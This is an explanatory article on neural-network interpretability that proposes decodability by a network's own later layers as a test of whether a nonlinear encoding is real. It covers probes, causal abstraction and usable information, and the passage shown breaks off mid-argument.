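# Decodability by a network's own later layers as a test of whether an encoding is real

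## Hidden states, probes and interventions

Decodability by later layers is a proposed test for claims about what happens inside neural networks. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks get from input to output, often report finding some quantity inside a network, such as the part of speech of a word or the day of the week. Strictly, they have found a formula that computes the quantity from the network's internal numbers. Few people object when the formula is simple. When it is complicated, some suspect that the formula itself produces the quantity and that the network never had it in any useful sense. Under the proposed test, a complicated encoding counts as real only if the network's later layers could extract the quantity.

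### Layers and hidden states

A neural network is a chain of functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write it as

$$h_1 = f^0(x), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = f^{\ell}(h_{\ell}), \qquad p(y \mid x) = f^{L}(h_L)$$

where $x$ is the input, each $f$ is a layer, and the last layer turns its input into probabilities over the possible outputs. The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$: a list of numbers, one per neuron. In a plain chain like this one, anything about the input that reaches the later layers has to pass through $h_\ell$.

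Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add some structure. The text arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a separate hidden state for each token. It processes them in blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information from one token's state to another's, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token's state alone. A normalisation step that rescales the vector comes before each part. Neither part overwrites the state. Each adds its output to it:

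$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h'))$$

The state at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier blocks have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. A block can read what any earlier block wrote, unless a block in between has removed it. Setting normalisation aside, as Elhage and colleagues do, each block starts by reading the state through a linear projection, which is a set of weighted sums of the state's coordinates. A single attention head often works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so no head reads the whole state. The individual coordinates are not special, because rotating the whole space, along with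 every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is an older design that also matters for this subject. It has one state, and it updates that state token by token, with the same weights at every step:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate for the new state, which the network computes from the current token and the old state, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The gate $z_t$, also computed from the token and the old state, holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each coordinate to replace. A second gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. In a GRU, the same update rule reads the new state at the next token, and so does any output layer on top.

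### A line, a circle and a ring

An encoding is the rule by which a hidden state represents a variable's value. A two-dimensional state with coordinates $(a, b)$ is enough to show the main kinds.

Suppose first that the network stores a temperature $T$ by moving the state along a fixed direction, say $(a, b) = T \cdot (0.6, 0.8)$. The weighted sum $0.6a + 0.8b$ then equals $T$. An encoding is linear when, as here, the variable has its own direction and a weighted sum recovers it.

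Suppose the seven days of the week lie at equal intervals around a circle, with day $k$ at the angle $2\pi k/7$. No weighted sum of the coordinates $a$ and $b$ returns the angle, because any such sum rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other. A linear classifier can still identify the day without error. It computes one weighted sum per day, using that day's coordinates as the weights, and picks the day with the largest sum. Whether the encoding counts as linear therefore depends on whether the variable is the angle or the name of the day.

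Distance from the origin is a harder case for a linear reader. Suppose the network stores "no" as a point on a circle of radius 1 and "yes" as a point on a circle of radius 2, with the angle free to vary. A linear reader divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line separates a ring from a smaller ring inside it. If the points are spread evenly and the two answers are equally common, the best line classifies two-thirds of them correctly. Computing $a^2 + b^2$, the squared distance from the origin, separates the two answers perfectly, so the information is all there and takes very little nonlinear arithmetic to extract.

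Networks seem to produce shapes like these. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists work that found days and months on circles in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, numbers on spirals in several other language models, and concentric "onion" encodings of token position in GRUs.

### Probes

Researchers usually look for an encoding with a probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from hidden states. They run the network on many inputs, save the hidden states, label each one with the true value of the variable, and fit the probe to the labels. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the states contain information about the variable.

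We learn little from that conclusion. Suppose a network receives two objects and, at some layer, holds a separate description of each. An MLP probe trained to classify whether the objects are the same will probably succeed even if the network never compares them, because the probe can do the comparison itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random from the same 45 categories, which the word kept wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have encoded these tags, because they were made up afterwards, so any success on the control task had to come from the probe memorising each word's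 tag.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Made-up tags |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task. But the MLP did nearly as well on the control task, whose labels are arbitrary, so its 97.3% on the real task is very weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also learned much of the control task, scoring 71.2%. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control score to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on the real task. So some MLPs fit arbitrary labels less well than others, but Hewitt and Liang had to use the control task itself to find the settings that work.

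If a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, because the probe can work out the answer from the input as any other model would. Even when a probe detects a property that the state does encode, that property may play no part in the task the network was trained on, as Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out.

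Restricting probes to weighted sums limits what the probe can compute by itself, but it also makes the ring almost undetectable. A linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising the consensus, notes that such a failure is weak evidence that the property is absent.

### The linear representation hypothesis

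That drawback would be acceptable if networks rarely used nonlinear encodings. The idea that they rarely do is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its popular form, from a 2022 paper on toy models by Elhage and co-authors, is that networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of hidden states. Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with pointing out that this could mean either that all the features a network uses are linear directions (the strong reading) or that some are (the weak reading). One good counterexample would refute the strong reading, but it's hard to see what would refute the weak one.

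There are decent reasons to expect many features to be encoded linearly. Most operations in a network are matrix multiplications with a constant added, and a feature that lies along a direction passes through these with little distortion. Directions also survive the rescaling in normalisation. Researchers also keep finding single vectors that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and adding or removing the vector changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives these reasons but still judges the strong version of the linearity claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

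Many methods depend on the hypothesis anyway, including linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden state. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* names the hypothesis as one of two theories usually taken to underlie work on them. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that a substantial fraction of earlier work uses the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools. Part of its appeal is surely convenience, since if every variable has a direction, researchers have a short list of things to look for and an easy way to look for them.

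Whether a linear probe finds an encoding also depends on which variable it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. The network linearly encoded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes for this were 99% accurate. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, which had first looked like evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

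The word "linear" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that features combine by adding their vectors and a feature grows stronger by scaling its vector up. A circle of days can satisfy the second claim while violating the first. Olah considers the second claim deeper, whereas Lee and colleagues list the same circles in their table of counterexamples. Olah also suggests a possible further condition, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but he is unsure whether it belongs in the definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a similar distinction mathematically, between features being represented linearly and being linearly accessible. Access is the relevant property when asking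 what a later layer can extract. No weighted sum returns the angle, so the circle belongs with the nonlinear encodings.

### Swapping parts of a hidden state

Any probe, linear or not, can show that a variable is recoverable from the hidden state, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Lee and colleagues treat these as separate claims, one about the formation of a representation and one about its use, and complain that the literature often conflates them. Testing use means changing the state and watching the output.

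Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of how to do this. One writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the hidden state, and checks whether tampering with that part has the effect that tampering with the variable would have. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, explain it with a task about pairs. The input is four shapes, and the answer is True if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

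$$Y_1 = (x_1 = x_2), \qquad Y_2 = (x_3 = x_4), \qquad \text{output} = (Y_1 = Y_2)$$

Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Its first pair differs and its second matches, so the answer is again False. If the algorithm runs on the base input but $Y_1$ takes its value from the source input, both variables are False. They agree, so the output becomes True.

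The same operation on the network is called an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on both inputs, replaces the part of the base's hidden state that supposedly holds $Y_1$ with the same part of the source's, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the network now outputs True, it matches the algorithm's prediction, even though neither input alone would have produced that answer. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons of the first hidden layer depend only on the first pair and another four only on the second. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs and therefore 6,561 pairs of base and source, and the network matched the algorithm on all of them. It also always matched when they swapped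 in both variables from two different sources.

Trained networks are rarely so tidy. The value of $Y_1$ will usually be smeared over many neurons that also carry other things, so there is no set of neurons to swap. The remedy is an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that rearranges the hidden state into new coordinates, some of them reserved for $Y_1$ and some for $Y_2$. The intervention then takes a detour:

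$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with its } Y_1 \text{ coordinates taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

The standard procedure for finding $\phi$ is distributed alignment search. Researchers choose how many coordinates each variable gets, then train $\phi$, usually a rotation, by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. They then measure IIA on swaps that were not used in training. Geiger and colleagues report that a learned rotation recovers the pairs algorithm from a trained network, even though inspecting the network's weights does not reveal it.

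A rotation can only find variables that have their own directions or subspaces, so using one as the alignment map assumes the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and someone who suspects that a variable is encoded as a ring would want to drop it and let $\phi$ be nonlinear. But Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted $\phi$ can match any network to any algorithm. Interventions therefore raise the same worry as probes, because a flexible enough $\phi$ can compare two objects that the network only stored, and the result can be mistaken for the network's own variable.

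Counting only linear encodings as real therefore excludes the ring, which a single squaring operation reads without error. But counting every encoding that some decoder or alignment map can exploit would include nearly everything. What would make a nonlinear encoding real, rather than a product of its decoder?

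## The criterion and the arguments for it

Under the proposed test, a nonlinear encoding is real only if some reader can recover the variable using operations that reader actually computes. A reader is a later component of the same network that takes the hidden state as input, such as an attention head, an MLP or the output layer. If only a decoder with abilities that no reader has can recover the variable, the encoding fails the test, because the recovery depends on the decoder's added abilities.

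The criterion in this form combines ideas from several authors. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, comes closest to stating it. She argues that a single hidden state carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, and that the decoding that matters is the one the rest of the network performs. But she uses this idea to design tests of whether a network uses a property, and she leaves open which decoders resemble the network's own. Turning her idea into a test for nonlinear encodings requires further work, starting with defining "can recover."

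### Three versions

Let $h$ be the hidden state and $Z$ the variable. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the reader class, which contains every function that the reader's architecture could compute with some choice of weights, and let $r^*$ be the frozen reader, the one member of that class that training produced. "Can recover" could then mean any of these:

$$\text{architecture version:}\quad r(h) \approx Z \ \text{ for some } r \in \mathcal{R}$$

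$$\text{adapter version:}\quad b\big(r^*(a(h))\big) \approx Z \ \text{ for some simple } a \text{ and } b$$

$$\text{frozen version:}\quad r^*(h)_i \approx Z \ \text{ for an output } i \text{ chosen in advance}$$

The sign $\approx$ means that the left side gives the value of $Z$, perhaps after a threshold, with an error below an agreed tolerance. The adapters $a$ and $b$ come from a small class, typically linear maps, and either may be the identity. The output $i$ could be one neuron, an attention weight or the probability of a particular word.

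The ring, with "no" at radius 1 and "yes" at radius 2, shows how the versions differ. Suppose the reader is an MLP with four ReLU neurons (a ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero). With suitable weights, the neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are now the two coordinates of the state. Their sum is $|a| + |b|$, which lies between 1 and 1.41 on the inner circle and between 2 and 2.83 on the outer circle, so a threshold of 1.7 separates the answers without error. The ring therefore passes the architecture version for this reader, whatever weights the trained network has.

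If the trained MLP writes $|a| + |b|$ to one of its outputs, the ring passes the frozen version too. If it instead writes $|a|$ to one output and $|b|$ to another, neither output alone gives the answer, since $|a|$ can be 0.5 on both circles. A linear adapter can add the two, so the ring passes the adapter version but fails the frozen one. If all four neurons ended up with the same weights, everything the MLP computes depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates. Linear adapters on either side can't change that, so the reader does no better than a straight line.

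An encoding that passes the frozen version also passes the other two, because the adapter can be the identity and $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{R}$. Passing the architecture version does not guarantee passing either of the others. Whether the adapter version implies the architecture version depends on whether the adapter can be absorbed into the reader's weights. A linear adapter $A$ in front of an MLP that first multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ can be absorbed, since $W(Ah) = (WA)h$ and $WA$ is another possible weight matrix. This argument does not carry over directly to a whole transformer block, because the block also adds its unchanged input to its output, and the adapter would alter that copy too. The implication fails for nonlinear adapters, because the adapter may compute something the reader cannot.

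Each version needs a different experiment. For the architecture version, one trains a fresh reader of the same design on pairs of $h$ and $Z$ and tests it on new inputs, which is roughly what the architectural bottleneck principle recommends. Success shows that suitable weights exist, but failure doesn't rule them out, since training may have missed them. For the adapter version, one trains only the adapter and keeps the reader fixed. This requires a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, because even a small adapter learns something from the labels. The frozen version involves no fitting, so success provides the most information about the network as it is. But the experimenter has to know where in the output to look, and failure may only mean that the reader passes the variable on in some other form.

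### Why the reader should matter

The main argument comes from the philosophy of mind, where people have long asked what makes an inner state represent something. Carrying information can't be enough. Smoke carries information about fire, but mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries exactly as much about smoke (Yetman 2025, *Representation in large language models*). If carrying information were enough, a heart rate would represent excitement and green leaves would represent past sunlight. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues 2026), a survey of how several sciences use the word "representation", gives both examples.

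Some philosophers have therefore looked to whatever uses the state. Ruth Millikan's theory emphasises the consumer of a representation. Nicholas Shea requires that inner states stand in relations to the world that the system can exploit, and that they interact in its internal processing to perform some task. Yetman applies a similar account to language models and illustrates it with a map of Toronto. The map carries the same information about the streets whether someone can navigate by it or can only soak up spilled milk with it, but only the navigator exploits that information. Yetman lets readers interpret "can exploit" using whichever theory of ability they prefer, and the three versions of the criterion differ in how they interpret it.

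Considering how the rest of the system uses a signal also makes it possible to say when the signal is wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person who wears prism glasses that flip the image and so reaches for an object on the wrong side. The visual signal carries as much information about the object's position as it would without the glasses, so a standard based on information alone gives no grounds for calling it wrong.

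The criterion also better explains what layers do. It treats content as information in a format that something downstream can use, so a layer adds content whenever it puts a variable into such a format. If content were just information, each layer could at best preserve it, because no processing step can add information about the input.

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory makes a claim very close to the architecture version. A relation between two activation vectors, such as the distance between them, represents a relation between things only if the network has operations that exploit it. Attention heads have one, the dot product, which compares the vectors of different tokens. Mallory finds no such operation in a recurrent network, which compresses everything into a single state. So the same geometry could represent something in a transformer and nothing in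 a recurrent network. The contrast may be too sharp for a GRU, whose gates multiply parts of the state by numbers computed from the state, but the form of the argument doesn't depend on that contrast.

Harding turns these ideas into a procedure. She splits the network at some layer into an upstream part that produces the hidden state and a downstream part that takes it as input. The network uses the state's information about a property if reducing that information as the downstream part decodes it, while leaving everything else unchanged, makes the network worse at its task. This is hard to test because nobody knows how the downstream part decodes, say, parts of speech. The weights specify its arithmetic completely, but they show almost nothing about how that arithmetic relates to nouns and verbs.

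She therefore falls back on probes as what she calls plausible proxies for the downstream decoding. An intervention $I$ counts as removing the property only if it makes every successful proxy $g$ less certain, which she measures by the entropy $H$ of the proxy's predictions:

$$H\big(g(I(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big) \quad \text{for every successful proxy } g$$

The test therefore depends on which probes are in the set. If one of them is more powerful than anything downstream, an intervention might hide the property from the entire network and still not count, because that probe can find it. Harding tentatively suggests that the probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same family should do as well. In a footnote she adds that one could also compare the complexity of the probes with that of the functions the downstream architecture can compute. She considers it an open problem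 exactly which probes belong in the set. The criterion addresses this problem by using the network's own later layers instead of probes that stand in for them.

### Weighted sums in the brain

Neuroscientists made a version of this argument earlier, and the objections to it carry over. They record the activity of many neurons and train a decoder, usually a linear one, to predict, for example, which object an animal is looking at. They prefer linear decoders partly because complex ones need more data than most experiments yield, and partly because of how the next stage of processing works. On the simplest model, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so whatever a linear decoder finds is available to a downstream neuron in a single step. DiCarlo and Cox argued along these lines about vision. The signals leaving the retina contain the object's identity, but extracting it takes a lot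 of further processing. In the inferotemporal cortex, much later in the visual pathway, some properties of objects are linearly decodable. On this view, the areas in between have reformatted the information.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticised their colleagues for inferring that a brain area represents whatever a decoder can find in it. A decoder shows that information could be read from an area, but the area might have no effect on behaviour. For motion, there is also causal evidence, because monkeys change their judgement of which way a field of dots is moving when experimenters intervene on the mediotemporal cortex. Other parts of the nervous system may carry equally good information about direction without affecting the judgement.

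Baker and colleagues add that "linear" may be the wrong class of decoder. It could be too narrow, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, and also too wide, because a real neuron receives input from only some of the cells the decoder uses. They also point out that in the retina example, a decoder that extracts objects from retinal signals does exist, namely the rest of the person's brain. So one could say that a retina represents objects only for its owner, much as an encrypted file holds its contents only for someone with the key. They conclude that usability is always relative to assumptions about the decoder.

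Far less of this has to be assumed for an artificial network, because the experimenter has the weights and can run the reader on any input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the source of the popular form of the linear representation hypothesis, gives a reason to expect a reader for any nonlinear encoding that benefits the network. Most of a network's computation is linear, so a network that compresses variables nonlinearly would probably do so to save room in the residual stream, and would have to decompress them before it could compute with them naturally. If that's right, some layer between storage and use undoes the encoding, and experimenters can look for it. The paper also discusses a worse case, in which a network does complex computation without decompressing the variables, but describes this as unlikely.

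### Encodings native to the system

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. On their account, one may relabel the system's variables with an invertible function before matching them to the algorithm's, so it matters which relabellings are allowed. Their example is the pairs task, for which the obvious algorithm computes whether each of two pairs of inputs matches ($Y_1$ and $Y_2$) and then checks whether the two results agree. They compare this with a circuit that computes $Y_1$, computes the final answer $D$ in one step from all four inputs, and copies $D$ to the output.

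This second circuit never computes whether the second pair matches, but $Y_2$ can still be recovered from it. $D$ is true exactly when $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ agree, so $Y_2$ is true exactly when $Y_1$ and $D$ agree. An invertible relabelling therefore turns $(Y_1, D)$ into $(Y_1, Y_2)$, and under it the circuit becomes the obvious algorithm. Interventions also carry over, but they are clumsier. Setting the algorithm's $Y_1$ to true requires fixing $Y_1$ in the circuit and replacing the function that computes $D$ with one that checks only the second pair.

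Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that the second circuit implements the algorithm, and to accept any relabelling as enough to show this. They hold this view even though, by a theorem of Sutter and colleagues, it implies that every network meeting some mild conditions implements every algorithm. For every question of the form "what if this variable had been different?", some operation on the circuit has the right effect, and one variable can be changed without disturbing the others. If explaining a system means knowing how to control it, the algorithm fully explains the circuit.

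They argue that not every such implementation explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces, and the explanation is that the child follows the obvious algorithm. The child should then also manage a version in which the second pair is arrows pointing up or down, because "same direction" can replace "same expression". They think such predictions have a good chance of succeeding if the encoding is "native to how the system works", but little chance if it is foreign to it. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, and they expect the right class of maps to differ between kinds of system.

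Readability by later layers is one way to make "native" precise, although Geiger, Harding and Icard don't adopt it as a test. The encoding of $Y_2$ in their circuit fails this test. The only component after $Y_1$ and $D$ copies $D$, so no frozen reader recovers $Y_2$, and linear adapters don't help, because no weighted sum of $Y_1$ and $D$ determines whether they agree. If the last component were a small MLP that received both values and had learned to copy one of them, the encoding would pass the architecture version of the test. Someone who thinks explanation requires only control has no reason to accept either result, so the case for the criterion depends on wanting more from an explanation.

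Sutter and colleagues faced the lack of such a principle in their own experiments. Nonlinear alignment maps scored almost perfectly throughout a network's training, while the scores of linear maps followed the network's performance more closely. This inclined them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they said they could not formalize the intuition. The linear maps were also suspect, since they sometimes scored higher than the network itself. The architecture version would probably be little help here, because a network has the same architecture before and after training. The frozen version at least refers to the weights, so it could distinguish a network that has learned to read a variable from one that hasn't.

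### Encoded but unused

A variable can pass all three versions and still play no part in what the network does. A neuron in the next layer might encode it perfectly while nothing later in the network depends on that neuron. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), an audit of a benchmark for drone intent recognition, defines the three notions in its title separately. A state encodes a variable $M$ if the mutual information between them exceeds some positive threshold. A class of readouts decodes $M$ if at least one member predicts it within a set tolerance. A classifier uses $M$ if setting $M$ to different values changes its output distribution.

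In their first counterexample, $M$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the state holds only $M^2$. The state narrows $M$ down to two values, but no readout can tell $M$ from $-M$, so the lowest possible mean squared error is 1, the same as always guessing zero. In the second, the state holds $M$ and an unrelated number, and the classifier outputs the sign of that number. A readout can recover $M$ exactly, but the classifier ignores $M$.

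In these terms, the criterion is a claim about decodability in which the network, rather than the experimenter, determines the class of readouts. It should therefore count as a necessary condition, and showing that the network uses the encoding also requires an intervention. Su and Zhang's definition of use is too coarse for this. Forcing $M$ to a new value changes every trace of $M$ in the network, so a change in the output shows that the classifier depends on $M$ somewhere, perhaps through an encoding other than the one being tested. Interchange interventions on the hidden state are more specific.

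Conversely, some vectors appear to affect a model even though decoders can't recover the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a language model carry out a task when a researcher adds them to its hidden state. The paper reports ten combinations of model and task in which the vector worked but two standard decoders built from the model's output layer did not recover the answer. An MLP probe, checked against a control with shuffled labels, recovered it in five of the ten and found nothing specific to the input in the other five. These results are consistent with the criterion, because the later layers evidently responded to the vector. But they suggest that the output layer alone is a poor substitute for all the layers that might read a hidden state, and that a decoder's failure is weak evidence that the network can't use the information in that state.

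Whether it matters that a variable is unused depends on the purpose. Baker and colleagues note that someone who fine-tunes a network for a new task needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it. The architecture version seems to suit that purpose best, since further training can change the later layers' weights. Explaining what the network does now requires the frozen version and an intervention.

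### Unknown readers and chosen readers

Harding's difficulty with parts of speech shows that someone can have a network's weights without understanding the reader. The post *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* describes a small network trained to add numbers on a clock face. Its investigators ran the MLP on every possible input and concluded that it multiplied sine and cosine factors, but they did not explain how. The criterion concerns only what a reader can extract, though, and this can be tested by running the reader without knowing how it works. The same post raises a deeper worry, that a network may have no unique clean algorithm for an encoding to belong to. The criterion does not require one, but without one, a readable variable might be one of several equally good descriptions.

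The most serious objection is that choosing a reader brings back the arbitrariness the criterion was meant to remove. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines a state $h$ as representing a signal $s$ whenever a readout $\pi$ recovers $s$ from $h$, that is, $s = \pi(h)$. Under a different $\pi$, the same state can represent something else. Baker and colleagues likewise find that thinking of representations as usable gives researchers no way to settle disagreements over which decoder is appropriate.

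The reply is that nobody chooses a frozen reader, because training fixed its weights before anyone proposed a variable. This works for the frozen version, but it is weaker for the adapter version, where the experimenter decides how simple an adapter has to be, and weaker still for the architecture version, where the weights are free again. In all three, the experimenter sets the tolerance and picks the variable. Any weighted sum of a reader's outputs passes the adapter version automatically, even if it corresponds to nothing a person would recognise.

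The experimenter also decides whether the reader ends at the next block or at the network's output. For the retina, this choice changes the result of the test. The visual system as a whole routinely extracts an object's identity from retinal signals, but a single downstream neuron that takes weighted sums cannot, so object identity passes the test only with the longer reader.

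## Measuring what a given kind of layer could extract

Each version of the criterion is either met or not, depending on whether the error stays below a tolerance. But later layers often recover only part of a variable, so it helps to measure how much they can recover. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the number of bits about a variable that a limited class of functions can extract from an input. Many authors call it V-information, after the letter that stands for the class.

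### The definition

Information theory measures uncertainty by how well a variable can be predicted. A function assigns a probability to each possible value of a variable $Z$, and its penalty is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true value. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and zero for 1. The entropy of $Z$ is the lowest average penalty possible when one knows only how often each value occurs. If $Z$ is a yes-or-no variable and both answers are equally likely, its entropy is 1 bit, because giving each answer a probability of 1/2 yields the lowest average penalty.

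Usable information restricts which functions may do the predicting. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of functions, each of which takes either a hidden state $h$ or an empty input $\varnothing$ and returns a probability for every value of $Z$. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Z)\big]$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](Z)\big]$$

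$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$$

The first line is the lowest average penalty that any function in the class can achieve without the hidden state, and the second is the lowest with it. Usable information is the difference, which measures how much the hidden state improves the class's best predictions. Here "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value the class can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

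Xu and colleagues add a condition they call optional ignorance. If some function in the class can output a given set of probabilities, the class must also contain a function that outputs those probabilities for every input. Without this condition, the best predictions could be worse with the hidden state than without it, which would make usable information negative. Ordinary networks with adjustable weights meet the condition, because setting the right weights to zero makes their output independent of the input.

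The three versions of the criterion correspond to three choices of $\mathcal{V}$. In the architecture version, $\mathcal{V}$ is the whole reader class, with outputs converted to probabilities. In the adapter version, it contains the trained reader combined with every permitted adapter. In the frozen version, it contains only the trained reader, with the chosen output converted to a probability, and constant functions. Enlarging a class can lower $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$ but never raise it. So if every class can express the overall frequencies of $Z$, the adapter version never yields fewer bits than the frozen one.

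### How it differs from mutual information

Mutual information, the standard measure from Shannon's theory, is the special case in which $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. The proof rests on an identity. For any predictor $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](Z)\big] = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z \mid h) \,\|\, f[h]\big)\big]$$

The first term on the right is Shannon's conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains even for an ideal predictor. The second is the average mismatch between the true probabilities given the state and the ones $f$ outputs, which is zero only if they agree. An unlimited class contains the function that outputs the true probabilities for every state, so its smallest mismatch is zero and its conditional entropy equals Shannon's. A limited class may not contain that function, and the smallest mismatch it can achieve is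 the information that is present in the state but that no function in the class can extract.

Linear regression is another special case. Xu and colleagues show that if the predictions are Gaussian distributions of a fixed width, each centred on a linear function of the input, usable information equals $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target. The $R^2$ of a linear probe is therefore the usable information for this class of predictions, divided by the target's variance.

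Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on direction. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but very hard to invert. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only fast computations, the input of such a function provides a lot of usable information about the output, but the output provides almost none about the input. The arrow in $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z)$ shows the direction of prediction. The criterion requires predicting the variable $Z$ from the hidden state $h$, because that is what later layers have to do.

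de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, work with the opposite arrangement, in which the hidden state is the thing to predict. They wanted to compress a transformer's hidden states so that one device could run the first layers and another the rest. They found that deeper states were harder to compress, and they attribute this partly to the limits of the models that do the predicting. Their result concerns how hard a state is to describe in full, and a state can be very hard to describe while one variable in it is easy to read.

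The other major difference is that computation can create usable information but not mutual information. By the data processing inequality, $I(t(h); Z) \le I(h; Z)$ for any function $t$ of the hidden state $h$. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted text has exactly as much mutual information with, say, the topic of the message as the plain text has. But a class of ordinary language-processing functions can predict almost nothing from the encrypted text. The same class can predict the topic well after decryption, so decryption has greatly increased the usable information.

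A network's hidden states can therefore gain or lose usable information about the input from layer to layer. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, tracked this in language models answering questions from a supplied passage. They read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier hidden state. Usable information about the answer rose through some layers and then levelled off or fell. In the Llama models, it was generally higher at intermediate layers than at the last one.

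Their class contains a single function with nothing to train, so it is a frozen reader. A fall in its score could mean that the answer had moved into a format that later blocks can use but the output layer can't. But they also multiplied the hidden state at one well-chosen layer by 5. On one set of questions, this raised the share that Llama2-7B answered correctly from 54.3% to 75.0%, and stopping the computation at the best layer gave 70.8%. So in many cases the output layer could already read the right answer partway through the network, and later layers then led the model to a wrong one.

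### The two circles in bits

The ring encoding, which places "no" at radius 1 and "yes" at radius 2, shows how much the extractable information depends on the class of layer. If the two answers are equally common and the angle is random, the answer's entropy and its mutual information with the state are both 1 bit.

A linear reader computes a weighted sum of the coordinates $a$ and $b$, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. It extracts exactly 0 bits. Reversing the signs of both weights while keeping the constant leaves the average penalty unchanged, because every point on a circle has an opposite point on the same circle. The average penalty is also a convex function of the weights, so it can't be higher halfway between the two settings, where both weights are zero. The best such reader therefore ignores the state and gives each answer a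 probability of 1/2.

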